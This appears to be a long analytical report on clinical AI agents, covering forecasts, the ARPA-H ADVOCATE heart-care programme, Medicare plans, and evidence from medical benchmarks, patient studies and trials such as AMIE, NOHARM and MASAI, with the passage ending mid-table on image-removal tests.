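In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

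Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect much earlier dates. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" for August 2028, and about 1,900 predicted the "first general AI system" for October 2032. The weaker definition requires one system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on school-level exams and learn an old video game. The stronger one adds harder tests and the assembly of a model car, but neither definition requires the system to treat a patient.

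These definitions fit medicine badly. A system that manages heart failure well doesn't also have to outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant, so that kind of capability will probably arrive before 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But a system could meet the weaker Metaculus definition and still be useless in a clinic. Neither survey covered permission to practise.

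### ADVOCATE, a forecast with a budget

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the US health department, is paying teams through its ADVOCATE programme to build an agent for heart care that the FDA could authorise. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, wants the agent to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone. His examples in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* are working out whether a patient is in heart failure and increasing a drug dose.

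In its call for proposals, *ADVOCATE Innovative Solutions Opening*, ARPA-H asks for two agents. A clinician would prescribe the first to a patient, and it would monitor the patient through medical records and wearable devices. It would answer questions, judge how urgent symptoms are, and change existing prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation. The second agent would supervise the first, letting safe actions proceed and sending doubtful ones to a clinician. ARPA-H says it wants to move beyond the current arrangement, in which clinicians approve an AI's output before it affects the patient. In *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it replied to one applicant that "more automation is preferred".

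The call sets out 39 months of work, and ARPA-H can drop teams after each of the first two phases.

| Phase | Length | Who takes part in the tests | Main targets for the patient-facing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 12 months | Synthetic patients | No worse than cardiologists; serious errors below 5%; appropriate triage above 85% |
| 1B | 12 months | People acting as patients or real patients, with cardiologists for comparison | No worse than cardiologists; serious errors below 3%; appropriate triage above 95% |
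| 2 | 15 months | Patients randomly assigned to the agent or usual care | Effects on hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events |

ARPA-H's limit of 3% for serious errors seems high for an agent that changes heart drugs. If ARPA-H counts errors per interaction, an agent at that limit would make 300 serious errors in 10,000 interactions. The supervising agent must correctly judge the accuracy of the first agent's output more than 95% of the time. If it were right exactly 95% of the time for both good and bad outputs, it would stop 285 of the errors and miss 15. It would also send 485 good outputs to clinicians, so they would review 770 cases instead of 10,000.

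That would save a lot of work, but the figure of 15 holds only if the supervisor is no more likely to fail on cases the first agent gets wrong than on other cases. Two agents built on similar foundation models could easily fail on the same cases. ARPA-H seems aware of this, since it says it is essential to develop and train the supervisor independently.

ARPA-H has chosen its teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are building patient-facing agents, and Stanford University is building the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. UpDoc's design is cautious for a programme designed to favour automation, because it checks every action its conversational model proposes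 against rules written by clinicians.

The patient-facing teams must submit their FDA applications within 24 months of receiving their contracts. For contracts from the second half of 2026, the deadline falls in the second half of 2028, and the randomised studies end around the start of 2030. ARPA-H now describes ADVOCATE as a four-year programme, so the schedule may have some slack. Authorisation before 2029 would be surprising.

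This is the most useful forecast available, because it specifies a task, a group of patients, a regulator and a series of tests that the agent could fail. It is also narrow. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the FDA can't authorise "an AI doctor", only a technology with a defined purpose, such as improving outcomes in heart failure. ADVOCATE could therefore succeed completely and still produce only one authorised use. The supervisor might speed up later authorisations, since ARPA-H requires a design that isn't tied to a particular disease.

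### Medicare's agents and the sellers' predictions

Oz's aim of giving every Medicare beneficiary an AI agent by the end of 2026 was more tentative than the headlines suggested. In March, he asked why Medicare couldn't start introducing agents by then, but immediately added that they might not be ready (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). He made a firmer promise for the end of the current administration, in January 2029.

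Oz also had modest tasks in mind. Healthcare Dive reports that the agents would help people find doctors or choose private Medicare plans. In an earlier interview, covered in Becker's *CMS’ Oz envisions agentic AI in the hands of every Medicare beneficiary*, he mentioned prescription reminders and meal plans for people with diabetes. Most of this is administration or general advice, and none of it involves diagnosing or prescribing. Trust could still be a problem. Healthcare Dive cites a survey by the health policy group KFF in which only 31% of Medicare enrollees aged 65 and over trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to access their records and give personalised health advice.

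By October, Medicare had opened an app library with about two dozen commercial apps, according to CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* (2026). That is far short of an agent for every beneficiary. In November, Oz's agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), published a roadmap for what the administration calls "clinical super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), the roadmap is non-binding, puts low-risk uses first and suggests that AI could provide parts of Medicare's annual wellness visit. The end-of-year date now looks unachievable, but the later one is still possible for tasks like those Oz described.

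Companies and investors make bolder predictions. The Spokesman-Review reports that Martin Varsavsky and Armando Cuesta of Certuma believe stand-alone AI will handle many medical services, especially primary care, within a few years. Certuma sells this kind of AI and already offers medical advice and prescriptions online in Argentina, where it worked with the national regulator. The Khoslas expect autonomous AI for some tasks by 2030, a prediction that also comes partly from investors in the field. Neither prediction has a published method that an outsider could check.

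Market forecasts are even less informative about autonomy. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the market for healthcare agents will reach $5 billion by 2030. Companies could reach that figure by selling billing and scheduling software, without any agent treating a patient. A professor of medicine interviewed for the paper called agentic systems "kind of a buzzword" and complained that people keep expecting next year's systems to do whatever today's can't.

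### The radiology prediction

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025), Deena Mousa reports that US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over the same period, so the real increase was about 10%, which is still unexpected for a declining profession. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, according to The New York Times. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

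Most radiology tools look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything on the scan, including things nobody was looking for. Hospitals therefore couldn't simply replace radiologists with these tools. Reading images is also only part of the job, so even a tool that did it perfectly would have left radiologists with most of their work. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and much of the rest talking to colleagues, dealing with patients and supervising scans.

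Because of liability, a doctor still signs the report even when the software performs well. Malpractice insurers and regulators have been reluctant to accept a reading that no physician has checked. The best explanation for the growth in demand for radiologists is that doctors order more scans, partly because digital imaging made scans faster to read and easier to share. Neither liability nor the narrowness of the tools explains that growth. Like digital imaging, AI could lead doctors to order more scans.

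There is a reasonable case that this time is different. A foundation model can work on many findings with the same software, compare a scan with old notes, and discuss the result with a patient. This weakens the explanations that AI tools are too narrow and that they can't do the rest of the job. There is also now a federal programme that pays companies to take an autonomous agent through the FDA, and a CMS roadmap for paying for one, neither of which existed in 2016.

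But general models don't remove the liability problem and may make it worse, because a doctor can check one suspected nodule more easily than a long interpretation of a patient's history. More demand for care could also keep doctors busy even if agents work very well, particularly since there is already a shortage of doctors. The number of doctors is therefore a poor way to score predictions about clinical AI, since agents could be managing millions of patients' blood pressure on their own while medical schools expand.

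### Capability and permission

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025 to learn how much autonomy so-called agentic systems have in practice. The interviewees included developers, physicians, researchers and a nurse practitioner. Nearly all said current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one researcher called the systems she knew "0% autonomous".

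The interviewees saw agents working mainly in documentation, insurance approvals, billing and scheduling. In one clinical example, an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators cut a clinician's work from fifteen minutes to five per patient, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. Several interviewees blamed hallucinations and inconsistent answers for the lack of autonomy. Others pointed to causes outside the software, including a start-up founder who said society has no suitable framework for letting a fallible system act alone when the stakes are high. The professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room. By that reasoning, ADVOCATE's choice of outpatients with a chronic disease is sensible.

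The 20 interviewees can't represent American health care. The researchers found some of them through other interviewees, and few were practising clinicians with no role in AI research. The interviews also took place before Utah's prescription programme began. The conclusion that fully autonomous clinical AI doesn't exist is slightly too strong, since in 2018 the FDA authorised software that screens eye photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. But that software does one narrow task, and the interviews are consistent with other evidence about broader systems. *The Spokesman-Review* found in spring 2026 that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine.

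Payment can hold back a system that already works. Insurers mostly pay for clinicians' time and activities, so a clinic that uses an agent to avoid visits may lose income. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) says current payment models offer few ways to pay for care that AI itself delivers. The CMS roadmap might change this. *DEA telemedicine rule settles prescribing flap* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the roadmap as part of the administration's most concrete effort yet to have insurance cover AI as a form of care, which could make AI the first point of contact in some settings. The article also says it is unclear who would be liable for mistakes and who would receive the money.

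Physicians' organisations can slow authorisation or make it easier, and the American Medical Association's position has become more precise. In October 2026 it released a framework for agentic AI, which Kallur summarises in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The association holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and can change as the evidence does. It tells health care providers to ask whether an AI can perform a function and, separately, what they should allow it to do. This is closer to the licensing camp's position than Whyte's remarks are. In one of those remarks, about ADVOCATE, Whyte warned that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight raises serious safety concerns.

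Adding a fixed delay to a forecast of capability therefore won't predict when a use will be authorised. In radiology, software that read some images well never gained permission to replace the doctor's reading. Utah gave permission without any breakthrough in capability, by waiving its own rules for one narrow task. For the diabetes agent from the first section, test results could help predict when it will choose insulin doses as well as a doctor. When it will be allowed to change a dose without a signature depends much more on decisions by the FDA, state boards, insurers and the clinic, which METR's curve doesn't measure.

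## Whether good test results predict safe care

The licensing proposals and ARPA-H's heart-care programme both begin with tests that involve no patients, and let a system move closer to patients as it passes. This works only if a system that does well at one stage is likely to do well at the next. Researchers have studied clinical AI at every stage from exam questions to large trials, but most of the work is at the early end. Fan and colleagues found that the evidence on medical agents comes mainly from public benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule), simulations, old patient records and small panels of experts.

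### Exam questions

Multiple-choice exams are the benchmarks least like patient care. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, the models averaged 78%, even though many of them were small. Most of the older question sets are now saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for the sets to separate better models from worse ones. Harder sets still leave room for improvement, and the models averaged only 24% on one of them, MedXpertQA. Newer models have since replaced the best ones in that comparison, so the gap has probably narrowed.

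A model's rank on exams doesn't reliably predict its rank on other tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks with checkable answers but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, behind a much smaller model with medical training. Language models graded the open-ended answers, so bias in the grading may explain some of the drop. Some models' scores also changed with the order of the answer options, which would be very unusual for a doctor.

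Contamination, a separate problem from saturation, happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer without working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do with a new patient. Exam questions and published case reports are particularly exposed because they circulate on the internet for years. An outsider who sees only a high score can't easily tell whether the test is saturated, which makes the score uninformative, or contaminated, which can make it misleading.

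### HealthBench and the newest scores

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests open-ended replies. It has 5,000 conversations, mostly between a member of the public and a chatbot, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging the model's next reply. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). A language model decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score is the total points for the criteria met divided by the total positive points available.

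Suppose a man asks about crushing chest pain, and a reply can earn 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining which symptoms are worrying and 4 for using plain language. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance earns 10 of 20 points, or 50%. If it also loses 8 points for suggesting he try an antacid first, its score falls to 10%. HealthBench averages all conversations with equal weight, so good answers about sunburn can hide this low score.

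Physicians couldn't mark thousands of replies for every new model, so a model does the marking. It seems to do this better when asked narrow questions than when asked for an overall impression. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which several language models gave absolute scores to the same material and agreed little more than they would by chance. A narrow question, such as whether a reply mentions an ambulance, leaves much less room for disagreement.

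OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the newest scores. Figures in brackets are the scores before OpenAI adjusts for reply length.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

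The length adjustment exists because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' questions, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads Astra by 1.5 points before the adjustment but trails by 1.8 points after it.

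OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for the best models, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress. Above a noise ceiling, differences in score mostly reflect imperfect criteria and marking, so HealthBench can be close to saturation with a top score of 58. Set-up also affects scores. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's figures after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Every version of the test ends with the model's reply, so none measures whether people understand the reply or what they decide to do about it.

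### Microsoft's orchestrator and the doctors it beat

In HealthBench, the model reads a conversation and writes one reply. A doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise that includes these decisions. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. Another language model has the full case and provides findings only on request. Each test adds to a bill.

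Microsoft's orchestrator prompts a model to imitate a panel of doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, and one tracks the cost. With OpenAI's o3 model, the orchestrator diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with 20% for a group of 21 experienced American and British generalists. The tests it ordered also cost about a fifth less than theirs.

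The doctors weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, so the comparison is a fair test of unaided reasoning but not of medical care. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard, and a generalist who met one would normally look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% therefore doesn't show how often doctors get diagnoses right.

The cases also all had a diagnosis worth publishing. In a real clinic, many patients have something that will pass without treatment, and a system that suspects rare diseases could send them for needless scans. The test included no such patients, so it couldn't measure this risk. The models might also have seen the cases in training, because the journal had published them. Microsoft reduced this risk by keeping the 56 most recent cases for its final test, as some models had finished training before those cases appeared.

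### Counting harmful advice

A system can name the right disease and still recommend a harmful plan. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark to test for this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and extended it in 2026. They started with 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, altering details to protect patients' privacy. They then made ten variants of each case by changing facts that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an irrelevant past illness.

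Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for these cases on a nine-point scale, where 1 meant that taking the action could cause severe harm and 9 meant that omitting it could cause severe harm. The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three raters agreed. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. GPT-5.5 cancelled her next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed going ahead with the dose more slowly, with steroids beforehand.

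Twenty recent models and four commercial tools that search medical sources before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, such as leaving out an essential test. The commercial tools did best, but all the systems did worse on variants of the cases, even though the right advice hadn't changed.

Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst system posed that risk a third less often. This is only weak support for the argument that critics should compare AI with the care people would otherwise get, because these patients' doctors had already asked for help and few would have done nothing.

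How much the omissions matter depends on how someone uses the advice. The automatic marker was strict and often counted a step as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add automatically. An agent that carries out its own plan has no doctor to add them, so strict marking suits agents better than assistants. In either case, the percentages are error rates on selected cases and don't estimate how many patients would come to harm.

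This benchmark has an unusually good check for contamination. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They then deliberately contaminated two models, giving one the public cases and answers and training the other on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern, so memorised answers to the released cases probably don't explain the results.

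### From actors to patients

Unlike written cases, actors can react to what a system says. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system for medical conversations. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues asked trained actors to play 159 scenarios in text chats with AMIE and with 20 primary care physicians, without telling them which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Google has since run similar tests with images and with a physician overseeing the system.

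The text format favoured AMIE, because doctors normally talk to patients and examine them. Actors also work from scripts whose writers have already decided what is wrong and which symptoms matter, whereas real patients may forget a symptom, play it down or bring up a different problem halfway through.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

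One of seven internists watched each chat live over a shared screen. The internist had to stop the chat if they saw an immediate risk that someone would harm themselves or others, significant distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the internist spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment to check that this supervision worked.

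No supervisor stopped a chat, but on three occasions a supervisor spoke to the patient about the conversation. One asked further questions to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. None of these counted as a safety stop, but the first two concerned advice about emergencies, which is especially important if no supervisor is present.

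Zero stops in 100 chats also doesn't show that serious trouble is rare. If 3% of such conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without any would still happen about one time in 20. The study can therefore rule out frequent serious trouble but not a rate of 1% or 2%, which would be unacceptable for a service with a million users. It excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or seemed to clinic staff to need emergency care, and no participant went to an emergency department, so it couldn't test whether AMIE recognises real emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this, but 100 supervised chats aren't enough to support their conclusion that conversational AI can be safe for most urgent care complaints.

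AMIE's diagnostic results are good but call for similar caution. Its list included the final diagnosis in 90% of 98 cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement without a confirming test. That clinician had been sent AMIE's list, so the reference answer wasn't fully independent of AMIE. This is less of a concern because accuracy remained high among the other 46 patients.

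Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the safety or appropriateness of treatment, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate one. The evaluators rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cheaper. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, so the plans reflect different information as well as different skill.

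Two findings suggest what simulations miss. Patients rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy. AMIE also became more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not it was right, so its confidence would be a poor guide to which cases it should refer. Goodman and Morgan want clinical agents to be less confident and more cautious.

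### When the public uses a chatbot

The patients in Boston had a doctor watching and an appointment within days, which people using a chatbot at home usually don't have. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues at Oxford studied how such people use language models. They gave 1,298 people in the UK scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

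When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3% on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often left details they had in front of them out of their messages to the models, and model responses frequently included a relevant condition that participants then left out of their answers. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same type of brain bleed in similar terms, but one received advice from a model to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help. Exam results didn't predict these failures. Tests in which another language model played the patient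 didn't predict them either, because simulated users communicated better than people do.

The participants were healthy volunteers reading about somebody else, and a person in pain might ask more questions or panic. The models are also old by now. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would narrow the gap. But confirming this would take a new trial with people, because test scores alone were not a reliable guide in this one.

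OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety evaluation of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, varying factors such as the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 responses with triage levels that three physicians had assigned independently, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

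ChatGPT Health handled moderately urgent cases well. But it rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were, and told people to seek care for 65% of the problems that didn't need it. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but in other cases it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, or with impending respiratory failure to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

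According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, ChatGPT Health was far more likely to change its advice when symptoms were played down in the case description (odds ratio 11.7). It also showed crisis support messages inconsistently in cases of suicidal thoughts. The researchers found no significant effect of race, gender or obstacles to care.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company keeps updating the model. The objection about typical use is partly fair, because in a real conversation a chatbot can ask how fast someone is breathing, and the answer might change its advice. But the Oxford study suggests that real users could just as well make the advice worse, since they leave out facts that a written case includes. OpenAI had also said at the launch that the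 product wasn't meant for diagnosis or treatment, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but that statement helps a worried user no more than a closing line about seeing a doctor.

The 52% is less precise than 960 responses might suggest, because 16 versions of one case provide less evidence than 16 different patients would. The figure depends heavily on which emergencies the clinicians chose to write, and it doesn't estimate how many users with an emergency get bad advice. Still, a chatbot for the public shouldn't send someone with ketoacidosis home for a day in any version of the case. OpenAI's models score around 95% on HealthBench Consensus, where the criteria include advice to seek emergency care. The two tests differ in models and format, but no one could have predicted the 52% from the HealthBench score.

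### Doctors lose some of the benefit too

The gap between a model's score and its users' results appears among physicians as well as lay people. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases from the team's harm benchmark. They did two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below several leading models alone.

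The transcripts suggest why. Physicians who used the assistant sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and they left many of its good recommendations out of their final plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's, so the physicians knew things that the model missed.

This gives some support to the Khoslas' prediction that doctors will make accurate AI worse, but the scoring may have helped the models. Wu and colleagues compiled the list of possible actions from eight language models' suggestions, which physicians then checked and rated. A physician might therefore have received no credit for a sensible step that no model had suggested. The physicians also wrote short plans for patients they would never meet.

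Clinicians can also lead models into error. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models would repeat a harmful next step after a clinician's reasoning had introduced it. Many did, though often inconsistently. Running a model several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most runs removed many of the harmful steps, and for 10 of the models it removed every potentially fatal one. A benchmark with neutral case descriptions won't reveal this weakness, because the error starts with the clinician's input.

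### Primary care in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has a language model tool that has been used with far more patients than AMIE has. The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the medical record. It checks what the clinician has entered at key points in a visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for a possible concern and red for something the clinician should deal with before continuing. The clinician stays in charge throughout.

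In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had a decision support tool called AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study is the best evidence so far that a general language model can improve routine care, and it comes from a setting where many clinicians have less training than doctors.

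This result also depended on Penda coaching clinicians and monitoring their use of the tool. At first, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in more than a third of visits. After the coaching and monitoring began, that share fell to about a fifth. A hospital that bought the same model without the coaching might not see the same benefit.

Fewer errors in the record don't necessarily mean healthier patients. The reviewers saw only what clinicians had written down, and a tool that prompts for missing details can improve the notes more than the care. When Penda later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study needs a very large number of patients, or sicker ones, to detect an effect on health.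 Penda has since worked with PATH, a global health nonprofit, on a randomised trial designed to measure patient outcomes.

### What it took to prove one narrow task

The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening shows how much work such proof can require. In Sweden, where the trial took place, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas, but it did not make the final decision. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations, and two read the highest-risk ones.

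Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to software-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Early results, published in 2023 and 2025, showed that software-supported reading found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

Finding more cancers wasn't enough to show that the software improved screening. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause trouble, and finding more of those would only lead to unnecessary treatment. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a negative result. If the software helped to find dangerous cancers earlier, interval cancers should become rarer, or at least no more common.

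The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began. Among over 100,000 participants, the trial recorded only 175 interval cancers, or 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with the software, but this could be chance, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could.

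MASAI is therefore strong evidence that this method doesn't miss more of the important cancers than standard reading does, and that it saves a lot of work. The trial doesn't show that fewer women die, which would take even longer to establish, and it covers only one software product in one country's screening programme. It gives no evidence for letting the software read mammograms without a radiologist.

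### Open-ended inputs

Some problems recur from one stage of testing to the next. Test cases tend to include complete information, while people leave things out or describe them misleadingly. Tests usually score the advice, but the patient's outcome depends on whether someone understands and follows it. Small studies include few rare, dangerous cases, and researchers have good reasons to exclude such cases from early studies. A hospital therefore learns much more when a system passes a later stage than when it improves its score at an earlier one.

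Developers can test only a small fraction of the cases an open-ended system could face. If a patient with chest pain can mention or leave out each of 20 relevant facts, there are more than a million possible combinations, before counting the order of the facts, the wording or a second question. Wu and colleagues found that even irrelevant changes to a case lower performance, so a developer can't assume that a system will treat similar cases alike.

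MASAI could give a clear answer without testing every possible mammogram because the women in the trial resembled those who would later be screened, the software always did the same task, and a score from 1 to 10 can be wrong in only a limited number of ways. Users of a health chatbot, by contrast, choose the task themselves, and their next message depends on the last reply. In the Boston study, staff had screened every patient, but two whose appointments were for something else turned out to want to discuss pregnancy or mental health, which the study had excluded.

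Developers therefore have to test a sample of conversations and estimate how often the system fails. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a severe error, a developer would need about 3,000 realistic conversations with no severe errors. A service that met this standard could still produce almost 1,000 severe errors in a million conversations. The estimate also applies only to the mix of patients and topics in the sample and to the version tested. In the Boston study, Google replaced the model behind AMIE with a faster one after 50 patients because the chats had become slow. The researchers expected little loss of quality, but 50 patients per model is too few to check for rare errors.

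Limits on what a system can do are easier to test than its responses to everything people might say. A fixed rule that stops the diabetes agent from raising insulin by more than two units has few possible inputs, so its developer can check them all before a patient uses it. The rule works just as well after the model changes. It would prevent an overdose of 20 units, but it wouldn't detect that the patient has stopped eating and needs less insulin. To detect that, the agent has to ask the right question and understand the answer, and only tests with real patients can measure whether it does.

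## Whether multimodal systems read images and signals soundly

Researchers have tested whether a multimodal system's answer depends on the image, as a clinician who sends it an X-ray assumes. When they removed the image, leading models often still answered, sometimes correctly.

### From pixels to words

A language model splits text into words or parts of words, turns each into a vector (a list of numbers), and predicts what comes next. To add images, developers attach an encoder, a neural network that typically cuts an image into small squares and turns them into vectors. Another layer converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The model then processes everything as one sequence, perhaps several hundred vectors from a chest X-ray followed by a few dozen from the question. An encoder can process a heart tracing the same way, using short stretches of time instead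 of squares.

This design doesn't force the answer to depend on the image. In training, the developer gives the model an image, a question and the correct answer, and adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. If the question mentions a fever and a cough with phlegm, "pneumonia" is a good guess from the words alone, so the model can improve without learning what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. It has also learned from written reports how radiologists describe pneumonia, so it can produce a convincing description even if it can't recognize the disease in an image. If the image is missing, the sequence is shorter and the model continues from the text. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage* that this training shortcut is the main cause of what they found at Stanford, though they didn't examine the models' inner workings to confirm it.

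### Removing and swapping images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) stress-tested six models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, before and after each change.

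| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, 1,141 *JAMA* questions | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 | 69.9 → 68.9 |
| Image removed, 743 NEJM questions | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 66.9 → 37.3 |
| Image removed, 175 NEJM questions that require it | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 | 46.3 → 3.4 |
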